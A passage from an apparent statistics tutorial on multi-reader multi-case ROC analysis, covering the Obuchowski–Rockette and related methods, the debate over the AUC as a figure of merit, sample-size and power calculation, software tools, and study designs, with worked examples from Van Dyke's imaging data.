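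The original choice of degrees of freedom made the method nearly useless in some settings. In *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Chakraborty recalls testing it on 2,000 simulated studies in which the two tests were equally good. A valid method should have declared a difference in about 100 of them, but this method declared none. Around 2001, Robert Wagner told him that the sample-size tables built on the method required so many readers and cases that Wagner doubted anyone could run a practical study. Chakraborty mentioned his simulations to Hillis in about 2004. With the degrees of freedom that Hillis suggested, the method declared false differences in 5 percent of the simulated studies.

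### When the estimated covariances come out in the wrong order

The estimate of Cov2 can be smaller than the estimate of Cov3, even though Cov2 itself cannot be smaller than Cov3. This happened in a study by Kundel and colleagues, in which four radiologists read 95 chest images on film and, at least six months later, on a screen. The estimated correlation was 0.38 between readers using the same format and 0.40 between readers using different formats. In Obuchowski and Rockette's original statistic, the negative difference between the covariance estimates would have reduced the denominator. Hillis's version replaces a negative difference with zero.

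In *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, Hillis simulated two identical tests to show what happens without that safeguard. The estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 was negative about half the time, as expected if the true value is zero. With three readers and 25 cases of each kind, the estimated variance of the difference between the tests was negative in 10 percent of the studies, so the analyst could not test for a difference. With ten readers, this happened in 1 percent. Negative variances were also rare when the tests had equal average AUCs but suited different patients. With the safeguard, the variance was never negative, and the method declared false differences in 4.1 to 6.4 percent of studies, depending on the numbers of readers and cases.

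### Fixed readers and fixed cases

If the conclusion concerns only these five radiologists, differences between their true gains no longer add uncertainty. MS(T\*R) therefore disappears from the denominator, which now comes entirely from the errors:

$$F = \frac{MS(T)}{\sigma^2_\varepsilon - \text{Cov}_1 + (r-1)\max(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3,\ 0)}$$

For Van Dyke's data, the ratio is 0.004796/0.000876 = 5.48. The analyst treats the denominator as known because it is estimated from many patients, and the p-value is 0.019.

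If the conclusion concerns only these 114 patients, the test doesn't need to correct for chance in the choice of patients. The covariances drop out and F = MS(T)/MS(T\*R) = 8.70, the square of the 2.95 from the paired t-test. The t-test was valid for this narrower question. F is larger than with fixed readers, but the p-value is also larger, at 0.042, because five gains provide only 4 degrees of freedom.

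With fixed readers, the analyst can also test each radiologist separately. Only the fifth has a significant gain (p = 0.02); the other four have p-values between 0.08 and 0.57. The fifth radiologist's gain of 0.100, compared with an average of 0.030 for the others, raises the overall average but also accounts for nearly three-quarters of MS(T\*R). It therefore strengthens the case for spin-echo imaging, but it is also the source of much of the doubt about whether other radiologists would benefit as much. The gain may be partly luck, since its standard error is 0.044.

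Investigators still publish confidence intervals that treat the readers as fixed. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight radiologists rated their suspicion of cancer from 0 to 100. The investigators calculated intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the patients, keeping the same eight radiologists in each, and stated that the intervals reflect only the sampling of cases. Such intervals are probably too narrow for a hospital that wants to know how its own radiologists would perform.

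### How the two methods became one

The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method analyses 1,140 pseudovalues from Van Dyke's study, while the Obuchowski–Rockette method analyses ten AUCs. Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods*, showed that the two F statistics have the same form. In Van Dyke's data, for example, dividing the mean squares of the pseudovalues by the number of cases, 114, gives the quantities in the 1995 Obuchowski–Rockette test.

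| Obuchowski–Rockette | Value | Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz, divided by 114 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS(T) | 0.004796 | Test mean square: 0.54676/114 | 0.004796 |
| MS(T\*R) | 0.000551 | Test-by-reader mean square: 0.06282/114 | 0.000551 |
| *r*(Cov2 − Cov3) | 0.000525 | Test-by-case minus three-way mean square: (0.09985 − 0.03997)/114 | 0.000525 |

The 114 cancels in the ratio, so F is 4.46 either way. The two methods give identical results if the analyst uses the same figure of merit, the same way of estimating covariances and the same degrees of freedom in both. In practice this means using the jackknife in the 1995 method and Hillis's degrees of freedom in both. If the AUCs come from fitted curves, the pseudovalues also need the shift that makes them average to the AUC. Before 2005, two investigators could calculate the same F from the same readings and still report different p-values,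 because each method used its own degrees of freedom. Hillis and his co-authors concluded that once analysts settle these choices, the decision between the methods depends mainly on which software they have and prefer.

Even so, statisticians have built on the 1995 model. It does not assume that pseudovalues are independent observations, and it accepts covariances from the bootstrap or DeLong's method as well as the jackknife. It also adapts easily to other designs. If every radiologist had read a different set of patients, for instance, different radiologists' errors would be uncorrelated, and the analyst would set Cov2 and Cov3 to zero. Obuchowski and Rockette had formally derived their method only for fully crossed designs. In 2014 Hillis showed how to derive the right test for any balanced design, meaning one that divides the readings equally, using only conventional analysis of variance.

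Hillis and Schartz add that the numbers in the 1995 model are easier to interpret because they describe AUCs. The test-by-reader variance is half the variance of readers' true gains. For Van Dyke's radiologists it is about 0.0002, so their true gains have the standard deviation of about 0.02 given earlier. If that rough estimate is right and the true gains follow a normal distribution around 0.044, the middle 95 percent of such radiologists would gain between 0.005 and 0.083. Almost all would benefit from spin-echo images, though some only slightly.

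### Gallas's method

Brandon Gallas of the FDA derived a similar test in a different way, using U-statistics. A U-statistic is the average of a simple score over every combination of units in a sample. The empirical AUC is a U-statistic because it averages a score of 1, ½ or 0 over every pair of a diseased and a healthy case. Van Dyke's 45 diseased and 69 healthy patients form 3,105 such pairs for each radiologist and test. A mean grade is a simpler U-statistic because it averages over single cases.

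The variance of an average depends on products of two scores. Two pair scores under one test may share any combination of reader, diseased case and healthy case, including none, which makes eight kinds of product. Gallas's method estimates the average product of each kind from the data. The number of products of each kind depends only on the numbers of readers, diseased cases and healthy cases. To predict the variance of another study, an investigator changes these three numbers and keeps the eight estimates.

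This makes it possible to change the mix of cases. The 1995 model combines diseased and healthy cases in one error variance, so Hillis and Schartz's sample-size program has to keep the proportions of the pilot study. The 213 cases it calculates from Van Dyke's data, for example, have to be 84 diseased and 129 healthy ones. Any other mix would require resampling the pilot data, which the program does not do. In their work on simulation models, Hillis and colleagues calculated that a study like Van Dyke's would have a 19 percent lower error variance with 69 diseased and 45 healthy patients instead of the reverse.

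Hillis later proved that, for two tests and the empirical AUC, Gallas's F equals the Obuchowski–Rockette F computed with unbiased covariance estimates and no safeguard against a negative Cov2 − Cov3. Gallas's method can therefore also produce the negative variances found in the simulations of identical tests. The two methods still differ in their degrees of freedom. With the unbiased estimates, F for Van Dyke's data is 4.49.

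Gallas's approach works only when the figure of merit is a U-statistic. This excludes the area under a fitted curve and the sensitivity read off such a curve at a chosen specificity, both of which the jackknife version of the 1995 method can handle. The free software *iMRMC* (Gallas, 2023) analyses AUCs, yes-or-no decisions and differences between scores, and it accepts studies in which some readings are missing. *AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels* used it to compare clinicians' AUCs with and without AI assistance.

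### The dispute over the AUC

The choice of figure of merit can change the answer much more than the choice among these methods. Smith and Hillis analysed Van Dyke's readings in three ways, each time treating both readers and cases as random.

| Figure of merit | Moving images | Spin-echo images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical AUC | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.051 |
| AUC from a fitted curve | 0.911 | 0.952 | 0.131 |
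| Sensitivity, counting ratings of 3 or more as positive | 0.822 | 0.920 | 0.020 |

Sensitivity alone does not account for false alarms, so the last row, which seems to favor spin-echo images most strongly, is weaker evidence than it looks. Readers would also have produced such a gain if they had called more patients diseased with spin-echo images.

Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, argued that the AUC can be the wrong figure of merit. They were responding to what they called the FDA's strong presumption in favour of the AUC for licensing computer-aided detection. Their evidence was a study of CT colonography, a scan used to find polyps in the colon. Ten radiologists read scans of 107 patients, 60 with polyps and 47 without, twice, two months apart, once with software that marks possible polyps and once without it.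 The radiologists reported whether they saw a polyp and gave each finding a confidence score from 1 to 100. Scores below 25 were meant for abnormalities that were probably not polyps.

The radiologists hardly used the low scores. A normal colon contains many harmless irregularities, and nobody could score them all. When a radiologist reported nothing, the data manager or statistician entered a zero, which became every radiologist's most common score. The remaining scores formed a separate, higher cluster, so the scores were far from following the bell-shaped distributions that the curve-fitting software assumed. There were also few false positives to determine the shape of the curve. The median radiologist had only two among the 107 patients in the unassisted readings. Most of the area therefore lay under a part of the curve that the curve-fitting software had extrapolated. For one radiologist,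 the empirical AUC was 0.74, while two fitted curves gave 0.92 and 0.95.

The AUC was also inconsistent with the radiologists' actual decisions. Mallett and her colleagues present five of the ten radiologists in detail, and the table shows how their results changed when they used the software. The last column, added here, averages the changes in sensitivity and specificity.

| Radiologist | Sensitivity (percentage points) | Specificity (percentage points) | AUC from confidence scores | Average change |
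|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 | Rose | +2 |
| 2 | +21 | −15 | Fell | +3 |
| 3 | +22 | −11 | Fell | +5.5 |
| 4 | +13 | −4 | Fell | +4.5 |
| 5 | +21 | −8 | Rose | +6.5 |

Radiologist 1 found no more patients with polyps than before but had one of the largest increases in AUC. Radiologists 2, 3 and 4 found many more, and their AUCs fell. Mallett and her colleagues concluded that sensitivity and specificity were more reliable than AUC and more relevant to patients. They chose these five radiologists as the best illustrations of the problems, so the table does not show how common such contradictions are.

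Much of this criticism applies to fitted curves rather than to the AUC itself. In one of their examples, a radiologist had given two healthy patients scores of 40 and 50, and the fitted AUC was 0.84. When Mallett and her colleagues raised both scores to 70, the fitted AUC rose to 0.96, even though greater suspicion of healthy patients is a mistake. The empirical AUC could only have fallen or stayed the same. The last column of the table is further evidence. If a reader gives only yes-or-no answers, the empirical AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, and by that measure all five radiologists improved, radiologist 1 the least. Mallett and her colleagues mention another colonography study whose investigators switched to the empirical AUC because their scores were not normally distributed.

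Better instructions might also produce better scores. Gallas advises investigators to ask readers first for the decision about the patient and then for a score, with a written rubric. He tells them not to ask for probabilities, because the score only has to rank the cases. Such instructions could help when a scan shows something doubtful. They would help less in colonography, where a radiologist who has seen nothing suspicious in two colons has no basis for ranking them. The AUC is much better suited to tasks in which the reader judges whether a visible lesion is malignant than to searches for something that may not be there.

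The harder disagreement is about thresholds. Radiologists 2 to 5 found more polyps and raised more false alarms, as they might have done if simply told to be less cautious. The AUC is meant to separate skill from caution, which sensitivity and specificity cannot do when they move in opposite directions. Mallett and her colleagues reply that the additional polyps were worth the additional false alarms. They cite research in which patients and doctors cared more about finding polyps than avoiding false alarms, and women would accept 500 false positives in breast screening for one additional cancer found. But an investigator who relies on such preferences has to say how many false alarms a detected case is worth, and the answer may differ between patients and those who pay for the follow-up tests.

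Smith and Hillis's software includes a figure of merit that makes this exchange rate explicit, the expected utility of the ROC curve:

$$EU = \max\,(\text{sensitivity} - \beta \times \text{false-positive rate})$$

The maximum is over all points on the curve, and β is the weight of the false-positive rate relative to sensitivity. If one screened woman in a hundred has cancer and one detected cancer is worth 500 false alarms, β is 99/500, or about 0.2. Averaging sensitivity and specificity amounts to setting β to 1. Expected utility still depends on the curve, so poor confidence scores cause problems for it too.

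None of this affects the multi-reader analysis itself, which works for any figure of merit whose covariances the analyst can estimate, so investigators can report several. *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, a study of stroke diagnosis, applied the unified method to the AUC, sensitivity and specificity. It used the Mann–Whitney U test, which assumes independent observations, for the percentage of correct answers, the readers' confidence and the time they took. The unified method could have handled these three measures too, because each is an average over cases.

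## How many readers and cases: sample-size tools

Van Dyke's study narrowly missed significance. A follow-up study meant to settle the question needs enough radiologists and patients to make another inconclusive result unlikely, but not so many that it wastes specialists' time. Investigators usually aim for a power of 80 percent, which is the chance of a significant result if the tests really differ by a stated amount.

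### From the test statistic to power

If two tests differ, the F ratio follows a noncentral F distribution. Its noncentrality parameter, λ, measures how far the true difference shifts F upwards.

Hillis and Schartz derive λ from the Obuchowski–Rockette test statistic. The numerator, MS(T), is *r*/2 times the square of the observed difference, and they replace the observed difference with the true one, *d*. In the denominator, they replace each estimate with its average over many studies. MS(T\*R) averages σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3), and the test statistic adds *r*(Cov2 − Cov3) to it. After an adjustment for the number of cases, the result is

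$$\lambda = \frac{r\,d^2/2}{\sigma^2_{TR} + \dfrac{c^*}{c}\left[\sigma^2_\varepsilon - \text{Cov}_1 + (r-1)(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3)\right]}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Van Dyke's data |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | The true difference in AUC that the study should be able to detect | Chosen by the investigator |
| *r* | Readers in the planned study | Chosen by the investigator |
| *c* | Cases in the planned study | Chosen by the investigator |
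| *c*\* | Cases in the earlier study that supplied the estimates | 114 |
| σ²_TR | Test-by-reader variance, half the variance of readers' true gains | 0.000200 |
| σ²_ε | Error variance of one reader's AUC under one test | 0.000802 |
| Cov1 | Covariance of the errors of one reader under the two tests | 0.000347 |
| Cov2 − Cov3 | Error that all readers share because the cases happen to suit one test | 0.000105 |

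The terms in square brackets come from the particular cases in the study and from readers' inconsistency in judging them. Both average out as cases are added, so doubling the cases halves this part. (Hillis and Schartz call the relation "directly proportional", but their formula correctly makes it inverse.) A reader's true gain is what that reader would show over an endless supply of patients. Adding patients measures each reader's true gain more precisely but doesn't make the true gains more alike, so σ²_TR stays outside the brackets.

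Suppose the investigator wants to detect a difference of 0.05 with seven readers and 148 cases:

$$\lambda = \frac{7 \times 0.05^2/2}{0.000200 + \frac{114}{148}\left[0.000456 + 6 \times 0.000105\right]} = \frac{0.00875}{0.001037} = 8.44$$

Multiplying the denominator by 2/*r* gives the variance of the estimated difference, so λ is the square of the ratio of the true difference to the standard error of the estimate. The standard error here is 0.017, and a difference of 0.05 is 2.9 times as large.

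With expected values in place of estimates, Hillis's formula gives 6 × (0.0010369/0.0004705)² = 29.1 degrees of freedom, which puts the 5 percent significance threshold at 4.18. A noncentral F with λ = 8.44 exceeds 4.18 with probability 0.80, so the study just reaches the target.

### Trading readers against cases

Repeating the calculation for other numbers of readers gives several possible study designs, each with 80 percent power. Hillis and Schartz's program calculated the number of cases for each design. The last two columns are calculated from the numbers of readers and cases, since every reader judges every case under both tests.

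| Readers | Cases needed | Readings per reader | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No answer under 2,000 | – | – |
| 5 | 213 | 426 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 340 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 296 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 268 | 2,144 |

Total reading time hardly changes between five and eight readers, so the choice depends on whether it is harder to find another radiologist or another 20 to 40 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. With eight, each reader has much less to read, which may make readers easier to recruit.

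In the three-reader row, no number of cases can raise power to 0.80. As the number of cases grows without limit, the bracketed part of the formula vanishes and λ rises to 0.00375/0.000200 = 18.7, more than twice the value for the seven-reader study. But the degrees of freedom fall to two, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from differences among three readers' gains. With two degrees of freedom, F has to exceed 18.5 to be significant, so power levels off near 0.62. According to the same formula, four readers would be enough, but they would need about 360 cases.

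Adding readers has a limit too. With an unlimited number of radiologists, σ²_TR would no longer matter, but they would all read the same patients, so the chance variation from which patients were sampled would remain. The study would still need about 75 cases.

These limits give some numerical support to Hillis and Schartz's advice to use at least four readers when the conclusion should extend to other readers and cases. Two or three readers are possible in theory, they argue, but four or five are more credible because they are more likely to resemble the population they represent. Four is only a minimum for attempting the broader conclusion and doesn't guarantee adequate power. Investigators sometimes use the advice to justify a panel. For example, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites it in a Singapore study with 17 readers and 500 cases. The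 rest of that study's sample-size calculation concerns the precision of a single reader's AUC, not the power to detect a gain from AI.

### Sizing a study with fixed readers or fixed cases

Treating the readers as fixed removes σ²_TR from λ and lowers the threshold for F to 3.84, so five readers need 126 cases instead of 213. It also removes the upper limit on power, so even a single radiologist could reach 80 percent power with about 330 cases.

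When the cases are treated as fixed, five readers need 166 cases. The number of cases still matters because readers are inconsistent, and judging more cases averages out their inconsistency. Without repeat readings, Hillis and Schartz can only put an upper limit on this inconsistency, σ²_ε − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3), so 166 is probably somewhat too high.

Treating the cases as fixed can raise power more than treating the readers as fixed. In the study with seven readers and 148 cases, power is 0.80 if both are random, 0.90 if the readers are fixed and 0.95 if the cases are fixed. The five-reader comparison gave the opposite order because the fixed-cases analysis has only *r* − 1 degrees of freedom, so its threshold is 7.71 with five readers but 5.99 with seven. With ten readers the penalty is small. *Sample size estimation*, a chapter of Chakraborty's online textbook, uses Van Dyke's data to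 plan a ten-reader study to detect a difference of 0.044. The study needs 163 cases if both factors are random, 133 if the readers are fixed and 53 if the cases are fixed.

### Which difference should the study detect?

The investigator also has to choose *d*, which often matters more than any of the variances. Hillis and Schartz recommend starting with the smallest difference that would matter clinically. If that study is unaffordable, the investigator can look for more money, accept lower power or aim to detect only a larger difference, and then recalculate.

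A study designed to detect a larger difference may have too little power for a smaller one that still matters, and its sample-size statement can make this easy to miss. Suppose a gain of 0.03 would matter to patients, but the investigator can afford only seven readers and 148 cases, which give 80 percent power for a gain of 0.05. If the true gain is 0.03, the power is about 39 percent. Reaching 80 percent with seven readers would then require more than 900 cases, over six times as many. With fixed readers, it would require only 2.8 times as many, the square of 0.05/0.03. The increase is much larger with random readers because extra cases cannot reduce σ²_TR.

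The size of a clinically important difference depends on the disease. *Sample size estimation for ROC studies DBM method*, another chapter of Chakraborty's textbook, argues that a gain of 0.01 could be worthwhile if it applies to a large population, while a gain of 0.05 for a rare disease might not justify the cost of new equipment.

Chakraborty also describes two ways to base *d* on a pilot study. The investigator can use the difference observed in the pilot or, in a "best-case" scenario, add two standard errors to it, taking the standard error as a quarter of the width of the confidence interval. For Van Dyke's data, these choices give 0.044 and about 0.088. The second value is at the upper limit of the confidence interval, so a study sized for it would probably be too small. Hillis and Schartz accept the observed difference when a figure of merit has no obvious clinical meaning, but otherwise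 prefer to base *d* on clinical relevance. Their policy seems safer, because investigators are more likely to continue after a pilot that happened to exaggerate the gain.

A study planned around a large difference needs fewer readers and cases. *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians* tested software that helps doctors assess brain scans after a stroke. It used the unified method to plan for a difference of 0.095 and calculated that ten readers and 54 cases would give 80 percent power. If the software's true benefit were half as large, λ would be a quarter of the planned value and power would be about 29 percent.

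A power calculation helps plan a study but adds nothing to the confidence interval once the study is over. Hillis and Schartz advise reporting the interval, because it shows which differences remain plausible. For example, if an investigator considers a gain of 0.08 clinically important, Van Dyke's interval, which runs from just below zero to 0.088, neither establishes such a gain nor rules it out.

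### Showing that a new test is no worse

Sometimes a new test has another advantage, such as a lower price or a smaller dose of radiation, and only needs to be about as accurate as the standard one. A noninferiority test addresses this. The investigator chooses a margin, *M*, before the study, and tries to show that the new test's AUC is lower by less than *M*, if it is lower at all:

$$H_0: \text{AUC}_{\text{standard}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{new}} \ge M \qquad\qquad H_1: \text{AUC}_{\text{standard}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{new}} < M$$

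The investigator calculates the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the standard test's advantage over the new test. If the whole interval lies below *M*, the new test is noninferior. This procedure is a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level.

Van Dyke's data show how a result can depend on whether a study tests for a difference or for noninferiority. The interval for the moving images' advantage over the spin-echo images runs from −0.088 to 0.0004. It includes zero, so the study did not show a difference. If noninferiority had been the aim from the start, the same data would have shown the spin-echo images to be noninferior with any reasonable margin, even 0.01.

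The only change to the power formula is that *d* becomes the new test's expected gain plus the margin. If the investigator expects a gain of 0.02 and sets a margin of 0.03, *d* is 0.05, and the table of readers and cases above applies unchanged. If the tests are expected to be equally good, *d* equals the margin, and with a margin of 0.03, seven readers would again need more than 900 cases. Proving that a new test is about as good as an old one can therefore take a larger study than proving that it is better.

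### Guessing the variances

The formula needs estimates of σ²_TR, σ²_ε, Cov1 and Cov2 − Cov3. Hillis and Schartz prefer to take them from a pilot or a similar earlier study. Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum, in *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods* (2011), add that such a study should resemble the planned one in imaging methods, readers' expertise and selection of cases.

An investigator without such data can still make a rough estimate. Few people have an intuition about a test-by-reader variance, but they may be able to say how widely readers' gains are likely to differ. If the middle 95 percent of readers' true gains cover a range of width *w*, then

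$$\sigma^2_{TR} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w}{3.92}\right)^2$$

because 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and σ²_TR is half the variance of the gains. If nearly all readers would gain between −0.02 and 0.08, for instance, *w* is 0.10 and σ²_TR is 0.00033.

For the error variance, investigators often use a formula that Obuchowski proposed:

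$$\sigma^2_\varepsilon = \frac{0.0099\,e^{-a^2/2}}{n_1}\left[(5a^2+8) + \frac{a^2+8}{R}\right], \qquad a = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of diseased cases, *R* is the number of healthy cases for each diseased one, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A lower AUC gives a larger error variance, so a cautious investigator assumes a low AUC. For Van Dyke's study, the formula gives 0.00109, which is 36 percent above the estimate from the data and would lead to a larger sample than necessary.

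Correlations are easier to guess than covariances, because covariances depend on the number of cases. Hillis and Schartz take typical values from 20 comparisons reported by Rockette and colleagues. The correlation between one reader's errors under two tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.59, with a median of 0.48. The quantity corresponding to Cov2 − Cov3 ranged from −0.02 to 0.014. These ranges are weaker evidence than 20 independent comparisons would provide, because all 20 used the same 529 cases and one of two groups of six readers. Van Dyke's value for the second quantity was 0.131, far outside the range.

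Rockette and colleagues also published test-by-reader variances, but 14 of the 20 exceed 0.125, which is impossible if every reader's true AUC lies between 0.5 and 1. Hillis and Schartz suspect that Rockette and colleagues forgot to divide by the number of cases. Dividing by 529 gives values between 0.00013 and 0.00087, which imply that the middle 95 percent of readers' gains fall within a range about 0.06 to 0.16 wide.

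In Hillis and Schartz's worked example, a researcher wants to detect a difference of 0.06 between two similar tests, using equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases. She makes the following guesses.

| Quantity | Her reasoning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_ε, for 200 cases | The average AUC is at least 0.85 | 0.000977 |
| σ²_TR | Experienced readers' gains span no more than 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Cov1/σ²_ε | The lowest of the 20 published values | 0.35 |
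| (Cov2 − Cov3)/σ²_ε | The tests are similar, so it should not exceed this | 0.05 |

The program calculates that six readers would need 172 cases. That number depends heavily on the value in the last row. If the tests were as different as Van Dyke's, with a value of 0.131, the same readers would need nearly 220 cases. The guess for σ²_TR is slightly low, since the conversion formula gives 0.00012 for a range of 0.06, but correcting it adds only a few cases.

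Better guesses would be possible if investigators published all these estimates with their results. Hillis and Schartz note that they rarely do.

### How reliable is a pilot study?

A pilot study replaces guesses with measurements, but its estimate of σ²_TR is imprecise when it has only a few readers. Assuming the model's normal distributions hold, a 95 percent interval for σ²_TR based on Van Dyke's five radiologists runs from zero to about 0.004, and that upper limit is 20 times the estimate. If σ²_TR is zero, seven readers would need about 115 cases to detect a difference of 0.05, but if it is 0.004, their power would not exceed 25 percent however many cases they read.

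Chakraborty (2010), in *Prediction Accuracy of a Sample-size Estimation Method for ROC Studies*, measured how much this matters. He used the Roe–Metz generator to simulate pilot studies with five readers and 100 cases. From each pilot, he predicted how many cases a main study with ten readers would need for 80 percent power to detect a difference of 0.06. Because he had set the true variances, he could find the true power of a study with the predicted number of cases. He counted a prediction as acceptable if the true power was between 75 and 90 percent, and he capped predictions at 2,000 cases.

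| Simulated population | Factors treated as random | Cases truly needed | Median prediction | Predictions cut off at 2,000 | Acceptable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar readers, varied cases | Readers and cases | 162 | 225 | 13% | 38% |
| Similar readers, varied cases | Cases only | 149 | 194 | 0% | 53% |
| Varied readers, similar cases | Readers and cases | 190 | 159 | 39% | 26% |
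| Varied readers, similar cases | Cases only | 69 | 92 | 0% | 48% |

When both readers and cases were random, most pilots led to the wrong study size. Predictions were much better when readers were fixed, as expected if the main problem is estimating σ²_TR. Where readers varied widely, the median prediction was too low, but for 39 percent of the pilots the prediction was at least 2,000 cases. An investigator given one of those predictions might well have abandoned a feasible study.

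Adding pilot readers increased the share of acceptable predictions, but slowly. With 15 pilot readers, more than in the study the pilot is meant to plan, the share rose from 38 to 48 percent in the population with similar readers and from 26 to 36 percent in the one with varied readers.

Hillis and colleagues reported in 2011 that their updated procedure gives average power estimates close to the true power, but wrote that the variability of the estimates needed further investigation. Their finding is compatible with Chakraborty's result, since a method can be right on average and still give a misleading estimate to most people who use it once. Chakraborty suggests comparing the prediction with other methods and with the sizes of similar earlier studies. It also makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible values of σ²_TR and, where there is a choice, to spend money on more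 readers rather than more cases, because a wrong guess about σ²_TR does less harm when the panel is larger.

### The software compared

Five free tools cover this ground, but they differ in what they accept and in whether they calculate sample sizes at all.

| Tool | What the user supplies | What it can size | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa sample-size program | Variances and covariances, from a pilot or guessed | Five study designs with two tests, including noninferiority studies | December 2017 |
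| RJafroc | Pilot data or variance estimates | Fully crossed studies with two tests | On the R archive, November 2022; development version 2.1.3, April 2025 |
| iMRMC | Pilot readings or variance estimates | Comparisons of AUCs, including a new mix of diseased and healthy cases | Java program 4.0.3, frozen; R package 2.1.0, September 2024 |
| MRMCaov | Readings from a completed study | Nothing, but it estimates the inputs for the Iowa program | User guide of 2025 |
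| MRMCsamplesize | Guesses, without a pilot | Fully crossed studies of AUC or sensitivity with two tests | 1.0.0, August 2023 |

The Iowa program, by Schartz and Hillis, is the most flexible. It accepts estimates for any figure of merit and can convert those from the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method into the form it needs. The Medical Image Perception Laboratory still offers it on its *Software* page, which now lists the laboratory's older analysis program, OR-DBM MRMC 2.51, as legacy software. Smith and Hillis's *Multi-reader multi-case analysis of variance software for diagnostic performance comparison* describes MRMCaov, which does the analysis itself and handles fully crossed, nested and partially paired designs.

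RJafroc, the R package by Chakraborty and Zhai (2022, *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Observer Performance*), is convenient for someone who already has pilot readings because it can both analyse them and plan the next study. Anyone who copies the worked code in *Sample size estimation* should check how it calculates the degrees of freedom. For ten readers and 163 cases, the code uses the pilot's mean squares, which gives 34 degrees of freedom and a power of 0.791. Hillis and Schartz's formula recalculates the degrees of freedom for the planned numbers of readers and cases, which gives 63 and a power of 0.80.

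According to the release notes for *iMRMC v2.1.0*, its developers now work only on the R package, which analyses studies but does not calculate sample sizes. They have frozen the Java program, which does both. Investigators may still want the Java program if the proportion of diseased cases in their planned study will differ from that in the pilot.

*MRMCsamplesize* (Robert, 2023) is for investigators who have no pilot study. Users enter the expected gap between the best and worst reader, and the expected change in a reader's result when the same cases are read again, instead of variances. These are easier to guess, but power depends on how much readers' gains differ, and the gap between readers is only an indirect guide to that. The package also uses (*t* − 1)(*r* − 1) degrees of freedom, the original 1995 choice that made the Obuchowski–Rockette test very conservative. With Van Dyke's estimates,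 this choice alone would raise the number of cases needed with seven readers from 148 to almost 220.

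## Designs in which readers share out the cases

The sample sizes above assume a fully crossed design, in which every reader judges every case under both tests. For a given set of readers and cases, this design is the most precise because it collects every possible reading. It also gives each reader the most work, and many of the readings add little information because radiologists tend to find the same cases hard.

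### Four ways to share the work

The sample-size program by Hillis and Schartz handles the fully crossed design and four alternatives. The table shows who reads what when a panel compares tests A and B on 200 cases.

| Design | First half of the readers | Second half of the readers | Covariances that vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | Cases 1–200 under A and B | Cases 1–200 under A and B | None |
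| Readers divided between tests | Cases 1–200 under A | Cases 1–200 under B | Cov1 |
| Cases divided between tests | Cases 1–100 under A, 101–200 under B | The same | Cov1 and Cov3 |
| Separate cases for each reader | Each reads a different set under A and B | Each reads a different set under A and B | Cov2 and Cov3 |
| Groups crossed internally | Cases 1–100 under A and B | Cases 101–200 under A and B | All three between groups, none within a group |

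Dividing the readers between tests makes sense when each radiologist has trained in only one of the techniques. It is unavoidable when the "test" is a characteristic of the reader, as in a comparison of trainees with specialists. Dividing the cases is necessary when one patient can't reasonably undergo both tests, for example because they are invasive or involve a high dose of radiation.

Investigators choose the last two designs in the table to save reading time. Giving each reader separate cases requires the most patients, and the grouped design is a compromise. Investigators could also group readers by specialty, with programmers grading an AI agent's coding tasks and lawyers grading its legal tasks.

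A design affects the precision of the comparison through the covariances it removes. Removing Cov1 or Cov3 lowers precision, because errors that the two tests share cancel in the difference. Removing Cov2 raises precision, because averaging over readers doesn't remove errors that the readers share. Giving each reader separate cases removes both Cov2 and Cov3, and since Cov2 is at least as large as Cov3, precision improves or stays the same.

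The next table compares designs using Van Dyke's estimates. Every reader judges 114 cases under each test they use, and every design takes 1,368 readings.

| Design | Readers | Cases | Readings per reader | Standard error of the AUC difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 6 | 114 | 228 | 0.020 |
| Readers divided between tests | 12 | 114 | 114 | 0.031 |
| Cases divided between tests | 6 | 228 | 228 | 0.030 |
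| Two groups of three readers | 6 | 228 | 228 | 0.017 |
| Separate cases for each reader | 6 | 684 | 228 | 0.015 |

The last two designs do better than the fully crossed one because they use more patients. If six readers judged all 228 patients under both tests, the standard error would be 0.015, but that would take 2,736 readings. Two groups of three readers come close to that standard error with half as many readings.

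### The price of giving each test its own readers

Hillis and Schartz used Van Dyke's data to compare a fully crossed study with one that divides the readers between the two tests. Their program calculated that the divided design needs ten readers per test and 135 cases, or 2,700 readings, to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80 percent power. The fully crossed design needs eight readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings, for the same power. Dividing the readers therefore seems to require 26 percent more readings and 12 more people.

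The real price is probably much higher. When different people read under each test, differences in their general skill no longer cancel. Van Dyke's radiologists differed far more in general skill than in how much they gained from the spin-echo images. The reader variance, σ²_R, is about 0.0015, compared with 0.0002 for the test-by-reader variance. With *r* readers per test, the variance of the estimated difference is

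$$\frac{2}{r}\left(\sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_{TR} + \frac{c^*}{c}\left[\sigma^2_\varepsilon - \text{Cov}_3 + (r-1)(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3)\right]\right)$$

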